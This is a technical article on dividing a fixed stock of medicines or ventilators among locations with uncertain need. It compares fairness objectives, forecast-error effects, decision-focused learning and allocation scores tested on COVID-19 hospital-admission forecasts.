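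The gap arises mostly when stock is scarce. With 250 units, the rule lets the towns meet 99% and 97% of their expected need. The exception is the village with a 95% chance of needing nothing, which gets no stock until the budget passes 282 units. Below that budget, the village is more likely than either town to have all its need met, but anyone there who does fall ill goes without.

An even split of the 150 units lets Town A meet 75% of its need and Town B 69%, and leaves 2.3 more units unmet in total. The table compares this with other aims. Where an aim depends on how the towns' needs move together, the figures assume the needs are independent.

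| Aim | Split of 150 (A, B) | Share of expected need met | Expected unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least total unmet need | 90, 60 | 89%, 57% | 54.2 |
| Equal share of need met | 71, 79 | 71%, 71% | 57.5 |
| Smallest expected value of the larger shortfall | 75, 75 | 75%, 69% | 56.5 |
| Highest expected value of the lower fill rate | 77, 73 | 77%, 67% | 56.0 |
| Best chance that both towns have enough | 106, 44 | 98%, 43% | 59.1 |

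### The same share for everyone

To equalise the shares, the planner sets E[min(Y_i, x_i)] / E[Y_i] to the same number at every location and raises that number until the stock runs out. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) uses a measure of this kind with priorities. Each group's expected allocation is at least a set fraction of its expected demand, and the fraction is larger for groups with higher priority.

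The case for equal shares is that they give people in need the same prospects wherever they live. For the two towns, they leave 3.4 more units of need unmet than the equal-probability rule does. The planner would get the equal-share split by counting each missing unit in Town B as 1.4 units, as with unequal harm in Hadley and Whitin's problem.

Equalizing the share of need met can raise total unmet need much more when one place seldom needs anything. Suppose the village joins the two towns and has a 5% chance of needing anything, with any need equally likely to fall anywhere up to 40 units. Its expected need is then 1 unit. Dividing the 150 units to meet the same share of expected need in each place meets 64%. To reach that share, the village must hold 16 units, which go unused 95% of the time. Compared with the equal-probability rule, this division raises expected unmet need in the two towns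 by about 17 units in total and lowers it in the village by 0.64 units.

The definition of a share also matters. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (Gao, Iravani and Sinclair, 2026) uses the fill rate, the fraction of a location's actual need that its allocation covers. If the planner averages the fill rate over many weeks, the even split gives both towns 76%, so it is already fair by this measure. Town B does better on this measure than in the table because a quiet week, when everyone gets a unit, counts as much as a week with many patients.

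A simpler approach is to equalise the stock each place receives relative to its expected need. Ata, Chen and Montgomery (2026), in *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication*, do this for malaria medicine in Liberia, where a health facility and the community health assistants around it share a limited supply. Their objective adds the costs of shortages and subtracts a fairness score,

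Σ μ_i (x_i/μ_i)^(1−α) / (1 − α), with α between 0 and 1,

where μ_i is expected need. Considering fairness alone, the planner would send every place the same multiple of its expected need. When Ata and colleagues weighed both terms, costs fell by about 6% compared with the fairness-only policy, and the policy kept about 98% of the fairness score.

The 98% offers limited reassurance, because the score barely changes when shares are unequal. For Towns A and B, splitting the 150 units into 90 and 60 keeps more than 99% of the even split's score at any permitted α, although one town meets 89% of its need and the other 57%.

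The 6% is easier to interpret, and the two-town example suggests why a compromise can add little unmet need. Total unmet need hardly changes near its minimum, so the first units moved towards a fairer split have very little effect on it. Moving 5 units from Town A to Town B raises expected unmet need by only 0.33 and narrows the gap between their shares from 32 points to 24. Moving 10 raises it by 1.17 and narrows the gap to 15. *On fairness and efficiency in nonprofit operations* (Ma, Wang and Zheng, 2023) found the same pattern in numerical tests of a model of a charity that serves communities one after another, where a small weight on fairness improved fairness significantly with a small loss of efficiency.

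Planners have combined such aims in practice. A 1998 lawsuit settlement required 19 drug companies to give $150 million worth of drugs to more than 150 clinics and hospitals in California over three years. Swaminathan (2003), in *Decision Support for Allocating Scarce Drugs*, describes the system used to allocate the drugs, which took account of efficiency, effectiveness and equity.

### The worst-off location

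A planner can instead try to help whichever location ends up worst off. Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz (2014), in *Sequential Resource Allocation for Nonprofit Operations*, maximise the expected value of the lowest fill rate,

E[min over i of min(1, x_i / Y_i)].

Their objective discourages both waste and inequality, because an idle unit in one place does not help the place with the lowest rate. For the two towns, it gives 77 and 73.

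Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by the expected value of the largest shortfall, E[max over i of max(0, Y_i − x_i)]. One more unit in a town lowers this only if that town has the largest shortfall, so the best split equalises the towns' probabilities of having the largest shortfall, rather than of having any shortfall. With 150 units, both towns are almost certain to run short. Giving each town 75 makes them equally likely to have the larger shortfall and lowers its expected value from 45.7 units to 41.5. With 250 units, the towns seldom run short together, so a town with a shortfall usually has the largest one, and the best split is within a unit of 110 and 140.

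Unlike the equal-probability rule, these aims depend on how needs move together. Lefèvre and Zuyderhoff (2026) make this point about an insurer's reserves in *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves*. The choice of measure can also change which location counts as worst off. A city missing 50 of the 1,000 units it needs has a larger shortfall than a village missing all 10 of its units, but the city's fill rate is 95% and the village's is 0%.

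The relevant measure of inequality also depends on whether the allocation is repeated. Gao and colleagues consider the expected gap between the highest and lowest fill rates on a single occasion more relevant to disaster relief, which happens once. For a food bank, whose clients care about what they receive over time, they consider the gap between the locations' average fill rates more relevant. In their experiments, maximising the expected lowest fill rate suited one-off relief. For regular deliveries, a rule that compares the current stop only with the stops still ahead did better, because it can correct earlier mistakes.

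In Gao and colleagues' model, the planner learns each site's need only when the truck arrives, so the order of visits matters. Suppose the truck carries 150 units and goes to Town B first. If Town B needs 160 and the planner expects Town A to need 100, each can have about 58% of its need, which is 92 units for Town B and 58 for Town A. If the truck goes to Town A first, it leaves about 75 units there, and Town B gets the other 75 however many it needs. Gao and colleagues prove, under restrictions on the number of sites and their distributions, that the truck should first visit the sites whose need is most uncertain relative to the mean. In their tests, most of the gain in fairness came from changing the route rather than the amounts.

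### Enough for everyone at once

The allocation in the last row of the table maximises the probability that no location runs short, which for independent needs is the product F_1(x_1) × … × F_N(x_N). With 150 units, that probability is 5.9%, compared with 2.5% under the equal-probability rule. The allocation gives Town A 106 units, more than its expected need, and Town B 44.

This aim makes sense if one failure ruins everything, as when a trial can't start until every site has its supplies. For medicines, it has the same defect as counting the clinics that run out: it neglects the place that is hardest to cover. Lefèvre and Zuyderhoff consider the corresponding criterion for insurers too conservative when central funds could cover one unit's failure.

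If the two towns' needs always rise and fall together, the chance that both have enough is the smaller of their individual chances. Splitting the stock into 90 and 60 then maximizes this chance as well.

### When a large shortfall is worse per unit

Whether the equal-probability rule is fair depends partly on how much harm each shortage does. The rule treats the fortieth missing unit in a town the same as the first. That seems right for ventilators unless doctors treat the sickest patients first, in which case a small shortage falls on those who can best manage without treatment, and each further missing unit leaves a sicker patient untreated. Food and water raise a different problem, because the same family may go short repeatedly.

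Relief researchers often include suffering directly in what they minimise. Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, argue for minimising the sum of logistics costs and "deprivation costs". Deprivation costs put a money value on the suffering of people who lack supplies, and they rise faster the longer people wait. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, include these costs in models for distributing critical supplies.

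To see what this does to the rule, let a shortfall of s units do harm g(s). One more unit in location i prevents the harm of the last missing unit there, g′(Y_i − x_i), whenever the location runs short. The best allocation therefore equalises

E[g′(Y_i − x_i), counted only when Y_i > x_i]

across the locations that receive stock. If g is a straight line, g′ is constant and the probabilities of running short are equal again. *A risk management approach to capital allocation* (2015) derives a condition of this form for insurers, counting only the outcomes in which the firm's total loss stays within its capital.

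If harm grows with the square of the shortfall, g′ is proportional to the shortfall, and the rule equalises expected shortfalls instead of the probabilities of running short. Towns A and B have the same expected need, so with 150 units this gives the equal-share split of 71 and 79. With 250 units it gives 104 and 146, compared with 110 and 140 under the equal-probability rule. Town B, whose need is less predictable, gets more whether stock is short or ample, because its possible shortfalls are larger.

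A curve that rises less steeply has a smaller effect. If the hundredth missing unit in a town does twice as much harm as the first, with a steady rise in between, the best split of 150 units is about 82 and 68.

When places differ in size, minimizing the sum of squared shortfalls can leave smaller places with a much lower share of their need met. Suppose a city will certainly need 1,000 units and a village 100, and the planner has 1,000 in all. The sum is lowest when each is 50 units short, so the city meets 95% of its need and the village 50%. Dividing each squared shortfall by the location's expected need corrects this, and the best allocation then meets the same expected share of need at every location.

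### Resources that change the need

A vaccine dose prevents need as well as meeting it, so the forecast distribution F_i depends on x_i, and 1 − F_i(x_i) no longer measures what one more unit achieves.

The effect of a dose may even grow with each one given, as a simple epidemic model illustrates. Suppose a town of 1,000 people mixes evenly, each infected person would infect two others at the start, and the vaccine protects completely. If a fraction v gets vaccinated before the outbreak, the fraction z who become infected satisfies

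z = (1 − v)(1 − exp(−2z)).

| Doses | Infections | Infections prevented by the last 100 doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 797 | |
| 100 | 659 | 138 |
| 200 | 514 | 145 |
| 300 | 358 | 156 |
| 400 | 188 | 170 |
| 500 | 0 | 188 |

At 500 doses the town reaches herd immunity, the point at which an outbreak can no longer grow. If a planner has 500 doses for two such towns with no contact between them, sending 250 to each leads to 874 infections in total, while sending all 500 to one leads to 797. The even split equalises what one more dose achieves in each town, as the equal-probability rule would, but here it is the worst division. With only 100 doses the choice hardly matters (1,458 infections against 1,456).

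Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, found that with a limited stockpile it is often optimal to immunise one population and exclude the others, a policy they call "arguably unethical". As they made the model more realistic, the best allocation became more even. *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* found that proportional shares do about as well as very unequal ones when doses are few, but do worse than them as supply grows. The example above isolates the towns completely, which exaggerates the advantage of concentrating doses.

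A diagnostic test that guides a patient's treatment meets a need, as a ventilator does. But a test that finds a case early may also stop its spread, and a town that receives more tests will report more cases, which can raise its next forecast. Gerding and colleagues mention vaccines and tests as possible future applications, but add that their framework would need considerable changes wherever decisions alter the outcome being forecast.

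A shortage in one place can also increase need in another. In the Liberian model, an assistant who runs out of malaria medicine refers the child to the health facility, which in Lofa County is more than 5 km away on average. Some families go, adding to the facility's need, and the other children go untreated. A planner who leaves these referrals out of the forecast will understock the facility. In the model, higher referral costs shift stock from the facility to the assistants.

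### Moving stock after the need is known

If the planner can move spare units once the needs are known, a bad first split does less damage. Suppose that moving a unit between any two towns costs ℓ, which is less than the harm L from a missing unit. The planner moves every idle unit that another town can use, so the expected cost is

ℓ × (expected total shortfall before transfers) + (L − ℓ) × E[max(0, total need − K)].

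The split affects only the first term, so the equal-probability rule still gives the best one. Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, prove a more general version in which the planner also chooses how much to buy. With a cost b for each missing unit, h for each leftover unit and ℓ for each transfer, the best stocks satisfy

αF_i(x_i) + (1 − α)F_D(total stock) = b/(b + h), with α = ℓ/(b + h),

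where F_D is the forecast distribution of total need. Every location has the same probability of sufficiency, because the other terms are the same for all of them. If transfers cost as much as they save, α is 1 and each location becomes a separate newsvendor. If they are free, α is 0 and only the total stock matters.

For Towns A and B with 250 units and independent needs, the best split requires moving an average of 1.9 units, compared with 4.2 for the even split. If a transfer costs a tenth of L, the best split saves 0.23L over the even split, compared with 2.33L when stock has to stay where it is. The planner can then choose a fairer or simpler first split at little extra cost, as long as some places have stock to spare and transfers arrive in time.

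The equality no longer holds when some places are easier to reach than others. Suppose three towns each need 100 ± 40 units, independently, and the planner has 350. Without transfers, each gets 117. If two of them can share stock freely and the third is cut off, the two act as one location with a need of 200 ± 57. Applying the rule to the pair and the third town gives the isolated town 121 units and the pair 229. With only 250 units, sharing within the pair lowers the isolated town's allocation from 83 to 79, because a unit sent to the pair is less likely to go unused. Correlation between the paired towns' needs now also affects the split, since it changes how uncertain their combined need is.

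For networks with many different transport costs, Fafe and Goyal estimate how much each location typically pays to ship a spare unit elsewhere, then give more weight to neighbours' needs at locations that ship cheaply. Compared with treating each location as a separate newsvendor, this saved about 20% to 53% on average, depending on the type of network tested. Average costs were 2% to 10% higher than those of the best solution for the same sample of needs.

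## Which forecast errors make an allocation worse

The allocations described so far are best only if the forecasts are right, and real forecasts are always somewhat wrong. A newsvendor who overestimates need buys too much, but a planner with 250 units sends out all 250 regardless of the forecasts, so a forecast error does harm only if it changes how many units each location gets.

### Errors that every location shares

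Suppose the true distribution of need in location i is F_i, but the forecaster reports G_i(x) = h(F_i(x)), where h is the same for every location and rises steadily from 0 to 1. The allocation does not change:

1. At the best allocation F_i(x_i) = τ at every location, so G_i(x_i) = h(τ) at every location.
2. The x_i still add up to K, and any allocation that uses the whole budget and equalises the reported probabilities is best under the reported forecasts, so the planner chooses the same x_i.

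For example, a careless forecaster might simulate each town's need twice and report the higher result. The probability that both results are at most x is F_i(x)², so h(p) = p². This raises the forecast of expected need from 100 to about 106 for Town A and from 100 to about 123 for Town B. The planner still sends 110 of the 250 units to Town A and 140 to Town B.

The error does affect how much stock the planner buys. The planner thinks each town has a 71% chance of having enough, when the true figure is 84%, and so values another unit at 0.29L instead of 0.16L. If a missing unit does $1,000 of harm and a new one costs $200, the planner will buy more stock even though the next unit is worth only $160.

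With smooth distributions, shared distortions are the only forecast errors that do no harm whatever the budget. If the planner finds the right split for every K, the G_i must be equal whenever the F_i are, and their common value defines h. The result also requires equal costs and equal harm across locations. In the earlier example, two locations have exponential forecasts, the budget is 10, and each unit uses twice as much budget in the second location. Squaring each F_i is a shared distortion, but it moves the split from 1.73 and 4.14 units to 1.83 and 4.08.

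### Overstating every need by the same factor

When Gerding and colleagues double both scales in their exponential example, from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8, the allocation stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the scales. They conclude that the split depends on relative need across locations, not on its absolute level.

That holds whenever the forecasts have the same shape and differ only in scale, because stretching them all by the same factor then distorts their probabilities in the same way. For exponential forecasts, doubling every need replaces each cumulative probability p with 1 − √(1 − p).

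Towns A and B don't meet this condition, because they have the same expected need but different standard deviations. The table shows what happens to the 250 units when the forecaster overstates both towns' needs by the same percentage. The last column uses the true distributions.

| Overstatement | Forecast for Town A | Forecast for Town B | Split (A, B) | Expected unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
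| None | 100 ± 10 | 100 ± 40 | 110, 140 | 4.17 |
| 25% | 125 ± 12.5 | 125 ± 50 | 125, 125 | 6.50 |
| 50% | 150 ± 15 | 150 ± 60 | 140, 110 | 11.5 |
| 100% | 200 ± 20 | 200 ± 80 | 170, 80 | 27.9 |

Overstating need makes an ample budget look scarce. The planner then favours the town whose need is more certain, when the extra stock should go to the town whose need is less certain.

### Errors in one town's forecast

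If the forecaster puts Town B's standard deviation at 10 instead of 40, the two towns' forecasts are identical and the planner splits every budget evenly. With 200 units the error does no harm, because 100 each is the best split anyway. With 250 units it raises expected unmet need from 4.17 to 6.50. Smaller errors in the standard deviation raise it much less.

| Forecast standard deviation for Town B | Split of 250 (A, B) | Expected unmet need |
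|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125, 125 | 6.50 |
| 20 | 117, 133 | 4.73 |
| 40 (correct) | 110, 140 | 4.17 |
| 80 | 106, 144 | 4.50 |

Doubling both towns' standard deviations would leave the split at 110 and 140, because only their ratio matters.

The harm from an error in expected need depends on which town it concerns. Overstating Town B's expected need by 20 units changes the split to 106 units for Town A and 144 for Town B, and raises expected unmet need by 0.27 units. The same error for Town A changes the split to 126 and 124 and raises expected unmet need by 2.60 units, about ten times as much. Either error reduces the apparent surplus from 50 units to 30, and Town B bears four fifths of that cut. Town B therefore gains only 4 units when its own need is overstated, while Town A gains 16 from the same error in its forecast.

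### Why small errors cost little

Suppose the planner sends x_i + Δx_i to each location instead of the best amount x_i. Expected unmet need at location i has first derivative −(1 − F_i(x_i)), as before, and second derivative f_i(x_i), the true density of need at x_i. For small errors, the increase in total expected unmet need is therefore about

−Σ(1 − F_i(x_i))Δx_i + ½ Σ f_i(x_i)(Δx_i)².

At the best allocation 1 − F_i(x_i) is 1 − τ everywhere, so the first term is −(1 − τ)ΣΔx_i. The errors add up to zero because the budget is fixed, and the first term vanishes. This leaves

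cost of misallocation ≈ ½ Σ f_i(x_i)(Δx_i)².

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation for decisions in general, weighting the squared errors by the matrix of second derivatives of expected cost. In the allocation problem, that matrix has the densities f_i on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because stock in one location doesn't affect the shortfall in another.

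With 250 units, the densities of need at the best split are 0.0242 in Town A and 0.0060 in Town B, so moving d units from one town to the other raises expected unmet need by about 0.015d² units. The increase is 0.015 for one misplaced unit and 0.38 for five. The earlier table of splits gives 0.33 or 0.42 for five, depending on the direction. For 15 units moved from B to A, the formula gives 3.4 and the table gives 2.33, because the formula treats Town A's density as constant, while it actually falls quickly above 110 units.

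Small forecast errors do little harm because the first unit sent to the wrong town does almost as much good there as it would have done in the right one. The probability density of a town's need measures how fast the benefit of another unit falls as the town gets more stock. This density is higher where need is predictable, so errors do the most harm there.

The formula also shows how forecast errors turn into misplaced units. Let e_i be the error in the forecast's τ quantile for location i. If these errors add up to more than zero, the quantiles exceed the budget and the planner has to lower the shared level. Lowering it by a small δ cuts location i's quantile by about δ/f_i(x_i), so

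Δx_i ≈ e_i − δ/f_i(x_i).

When each e_i is proportional to 1/f_i(x_i), the cuts cancel the errors exactly. Any small distortion shared by all the forecasts produces errors in this pattern. Even large errors elsewhere in a town's distribution don't affect the split, as long as the forecast is right near τ.

The loss from an error is sometimes proportional to the error rather than to its square. For example, the village with a 5% chance of needing anything should get none of the 250 units. Each unit that the planner wrongly sends there has at most a 5% chance of being used, compared with 16% in either town, so it wastes at least 0.11 units on average, and halving this error only halves the loss.

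### Fitting the forecast to the decision

A planner can use past records to set a forecasting model's parameters in two ways. Fitting first means choosing the parameters that make the recorded needs most probable, then allocating with the resulting forecast. Direct training, also called end-to-end or decision-focused learning, means choosing the parameters whose allocations would have left the least unmet need in the past.

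*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with enough data, fitting first does at least as well as training directly on the planner's objective when the model can represent the true distribution, because fitting first uses the data more efficiently. When the model can't represent the true distribution, the order reverses. Both results also hold under constraints such as a budget.

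One of their experiments has five products and a total stock of 40. The products have expected demands of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model assumes that product j has an expected demand of jθ and has to estimate θ, whose true value is 3. With 10 to 50 past observations, fitting first did best when the model had the right standard deviations. When the model wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 1 + 0.9j for product j, direct training did better than fitting first, and sample average approximation, which uses no model, did best.

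With the wrong model, fitting first causes an allocation error that direct training can correct. With unlimited data, fitting gives θ = 3 and an expected demand of 45, so the planner has to cut 5 units. The best allocation cuts one unit from each product, but the wrong standard deviations lead the planner to cut 0.5 units from the first and 1.5 from the fifth. This raises unmet demand by 0.07 units, from 5.42 under the best allocation.

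Direct training would settle on θ = 3.9 instead, which overstates every demand by 30%. The planner then thinks it must cut 18.5 units, and the wrong standard deviations lead it to cut 1.9 from the first product and 5.5 from the fifth. The result is 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, which is exactly the best allocation because the two errors cancel.

They cancel only at that budget, though. With 45 units, the model with θ = 3 makes no cuts and gives the best allocation, while the one with θ = 3.9 leaves an extra 0.12 units unmet. A planner whose budget varies would have to train the model on many budgets or retrain it whenever the budget changes.

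Real models are usually somewhat wrong. Lan and colleagues study the case where the model's error is about as large as the error from limited data. In that case, fitting first varies least from sample to sample, sample average approximation has the least systematic error, and direct training falls between them on both measures. No method is always best, but direct training had the lowest loss in their newsvendor tests of this case, although those tests had no budget. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan, 2025) also finds that fitting first can be better when the model is nearly right.

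Two recent studies compare the approaches on larger problems with limited stock. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) covers ordering 50 or 100 products under a limit on total stock, using 500 simulated records in which demand depended on observable features. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (Lin, Chen and Wang, 2026) covers stocking 20 resources under two group budgets, then using them to serve 30 kinds of demand. Its results are averages over 50 runs, each with 200 simulated records. The table gives the average cost on new data. For Lin and colleagues, it shows the best method of each type.

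| Study | Test | Fitting first | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristian and colleagues | 50 products | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Cristian and colleagues | 100 products | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Demand linear in the features | 947 | 951 |
| Lin and colleagues | Demand cubic in the features | 1,607 | 1,458 |
| Lin and colleagues | Demand quintic in the features | 6,554 | 6,032 |

In the first study, direct training reduced costs by 5% and 11% compared with fitting a forecast first. But the fit-first method predicted only demands, not their spread, so it couldn't apply the equal-probability rule. A third method kept some of the spread by choosing the best orders for the past records most similar to the new case. Its costs, 19.6 and 6.2, were about the same as those of fitting first, though matching similar records is a crude way to estimate a distribution from 500 records. With 50 products,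 direct training also took 16 seconds for each pass through the data, compared with about one second for fitting first.

The results of Lin and colleagues match the theory. Their fit-first methods use linear regression, which is the right model when demand is linear, and in that case they do slightly better than direct training. When demand is cubic, the regression is wrong and direct training gives 9% lower costs. But the directly trained model was a neural network, which can fit curves that a linear regression can't, so some of the 9% may come from the more flexible model rather than the training method. Fitting the same network to demand first, and then allocating, would separate the two effects.

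## Scoring forecasts by the allocations they lead to

The usual measures of forecast accuracy can mislead a planner with a fixed budget, because some large errors do not change how the budget is divided, and some small ones change it a lot. Gerding and colleagues propose judging a forecast by the allocation it leads to. They calculate how much need would have gone unmet if a planner had trusted the forecast completely when dividing the budget. The forecast's allocation score is the part of that unmet need that a better division could have prevented.

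### Avoidable unmet need

The calculation has to wait until the needs have occurred. It then takes three steps.

1. Compute the forecast's best allocation, which gives each location the quantile of its forecast need at the shared level τ.
2. Apply that allocation to the needs that occurred, y_1, …, y_N, and add up the shortfalls.
3. Subtract the unmet need that even an oracle could not have avoided, which is total need minus K, or zero if the budget covers everyone.

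In symbols, the score is

L × [max(0, y_1 − x_1) + … + max(0, y_N − x_N) − max(0, y_1 + … + y_N − K)].

The best possible score is 0. If L is 1, the score is a number of ventilators or treatments, which means more to a health official than most statistical scores do.

Gerding and colleagues illustrate this with their two locations whose forecasts are exponential, with scales 1 and 4. Suppose the locations turn out to need 1 and 10 units. With a budget of 5, the best allocation under the forecast is 1 and 4, which leaves 6 units unmet at the second location. Total need is 11, so an oracle would also have left 6 unmet, and the score is 0. With a budget of 10, the allocation is 2 and 8, which leaves 2 units unmet. An oracle would have sent 1 and 9 and left 1 unmet, so the score is 1.

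That avoidable unit of unmet need corresponds to the unit left unused at the first location. In general, the score (with L = 1) is the smaller of total unmet need and total leftover stock. When total need exceeds the budget, the score equals the leftover stock, because every leftover unit could have met a need elsewhere. When the budget exceeds total need, it equals the unmet need, because every shortfall was avoidable.

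| Budget | Allocation | Unmet need | Leftover stock | Allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.2, 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.4, 9.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 3, 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The forecast is equally wrong in every row. It implies that the second location should get four times as much as the first, but it needed ten times as much. The mistake does the most harm when the budget equals total need, and none when the budget is 5 or less, or 12.5 or more. A score of 0 is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast if stock was very short or very plentiful.

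Subtracting the oracle's unmet need lowers every forecast's score for a given week by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the forecasts compare. It does make the scores easier to read, because otherwise every forecast would get a very large score in a week when need was twice the budget.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A score can tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believe. A proper score never does. By their own lights, forecasters can't expect a better score from any other report than from an honest one. If F is what the forecaster believes, G is any other forecast, S is the score and a lower score is better, this means that

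E_F[S(F, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(G, Y)],

where E_F is the expected value if F is right.

The CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, used an improper score until its 2018/19 edition, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). Forecasters assigned probabilities to categories of flu activity and were scored by the logarithm of the total probability they had given to the actual category and its near neighbours. Suppose one category on either side counts as near, and a forecaster is sure that the outcome will be category 1 or category 3, each equally likely. An honest forecast scores log 0.5 in either case. A forecast that puts all the probability on category 2 scores log 1, the best possible score, although the forecaster knows that category 2 won't happen.

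The allocation score is proper, and the proof is short. A forecaster who believes F can report it, in which case the planner sends the allocation x^F, or can report G, in which case the planner sends x^G. Both allocations divide the same budget. Since x^F has the lowest expected unmet need under F of all such divisions,

E_F[unmet need under x^F] ≤ E_F[unmet need under x^G].

The oracle's unmet need depends only on K and on the needs that occur, so subtracting it reduces both sides of the inequality by the same expected amount, and the inequality still holds. Gerding and colleagues note that the argument applies to any decision problem with a stated loss, as long as the score is the loss from the decision that looks best under the forecast.

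With a budget of 250 units, a forecaster who believes that Town A needs 100 ± 10 units and Town B needs 100 ± 40, independently, would expect a score of about 1.9 from reporting those beliefs. Reporting 100 ± 10 for both towns would split the budget evenly and raise the expected score to about 4.2.

Forecasts that lead to the same allocation get the same allocation score, even if one of them has an error that all locations share. The score is therefore not strictly proper, meaning that some dishonest reports do as well in expectation as honest ones. The score gives forecasters no reason to distort their forecasts, but it also gives them no reason to correct a shared error that leaves the allocation unchanged.

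### The weighted interval score

Most epidemic forecasters are judged by the weighted interval score (WIS). *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls it the "de facto standard" for probabilistic forecasts. Bracher and colleagues explain how it works for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, whose 23 quantiles form a median and 11 central intervals.

The score for an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is its width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Town B's 80% interval runs from 48.7 to 151.3. If the town needs 170 units, the score is 102.5 for the width plus 187.4 for the miss, or 289.9. The WIS multiplies this by α/2, which is 0.1 here, to give 29.0. It then sums these weighted scores over all the intervals, adds half the distance between the outcome and the forecast median, and divides the total by the number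 of intervals plus one half.

That 29.0 is also the sum of two quantile losses, 16.9 at the 0.9 quantile and 12.1 at the 0.1 quantile. The same is true of the other intervals, so the whole score reduces to

WIS = (2/23) × (sum of the quantile losses at the 23 levels).

With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which is the area under the squared gap between the forecast distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

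CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The CRPS equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. Each level τ corresponds to a newsvendor for whom the cost of a unit of stock is 1 − τ times the harm from a missing unit. The CRPS therefore measures how well a forecast would have served, on average, newsvendors whose ratios of cost to harm are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each buying for one location with no limit on the amount.

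This average is sensible, but Gerding and colleagues point out that the WIS has its usual weights because they make it approximate the CRPS, not because they match any public health decision. Bracher and colleagues say that other weights may suit other applications.

The two kinds of score can give completely different results. The table compares three pairs of exponential forecasts for the two locations that needed 1 and 10 units, with a budget of 10.

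| Forecast scales | Allocation | Allocation score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2, 8 | 1 | 2.45 |
| 2 and 8 | 2, 8 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.9, 9.1 | 0 | 4.68 |

Doubling the scales from 1 and 4 to 2 and 8 improves the CRPS considerably but does not change the allocation. The third forecast predicts a tenth of the need that occurred and has by far the worst CRPS, but it gets the ratio between the locations right, so its allocation score is 0 at every budget. It would still be a poor guide for an official deciding how many units to buy.

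If a forecaster raises Town A's expected need by 20 units, only Town A's contribution to the WIS changes. In the allocation score, the increase also changes the shared level τ, and therefore the stock of every other town. With 250 units to allocate, Town B's stock would drop from 140 to 124 even though its forecast is the same.

### When nobody knows the budget yet

A forecast can be good enough for one budget and poor for another. For example, understating Town B's standard deviation worsens the allocation of 250 units but not of 200, so the error doesn't affect the score at K = 200.

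Gerding and colleagues therefore define an integrated allocation score, which averages over possible budgets:

∫ S(F, y; K) p(K) dK,

where S(F, y; K) is the allocation score at budget K and p(K) is the weight on that budget. An honest forecast has the lowest expected score at every K, so it also has the lowest expected average, provided that the weights don't depend on the forecast.

The average score depends a good deal on how the budgets are weighted. For the forecast with scales 1 and 4, it is 0.23 over budgets spread evenly from 0 to 20, because most of those budgets are too small or too large for the error to do much harm. It is 0.95 over budgets from 10 to 12.

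### A test on COVID-19 hospital admissions

Gerding and colleagues tested the score on forecasts that teams had sent to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub around the first Omicron wave in the United States. The forecasts, made on 15 Mondays from 22 November 2021 to 28 February 2022, were of new hospital admissions 14 days ahead in each state and Washington, DC. The researchers assumed that each admission needs one unit of an unspecified resource and that 15,000 units are available, which is too few at the peak of the wave and more than enough before and after it.

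They added two benchmarks to represent what health officials commonly do. One divides the stock among the states in proportion to population. The other is the Hub's baseline model, which predicts that admissions will stay at their latest level, with a spread around it.

For 3 January 2022, near the national peak, 10 models had submitted forecasts. The table shows some of them.

| Method | Allocation score | Mean WIS |
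|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Split by population | 865 | – |
| Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| Hub baseline | 1,175 | 170 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 213 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to actual admissions in many states than those of CU-select, which were generally too low. But the allocation based on JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts gave too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, when Florida and California could have used the stock. CU-select's forecasts led to similar mistakes, notably in Ohio, but were more accurate about the states' relative needs.

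There were 19,581 admissions that day, so even the best division of the 15,000 units would have left about 4,600 units of need unmet. Because need exceeded the budget, each score is also the number of units left unused. CU-select's allocation would have left 4.5% of the budget unused and JHUAPL-Bucky's 9.1%. That difference of 689 units is large enough to matter to a planner, but this would be hard to tell from WIS values of 133 and 102.

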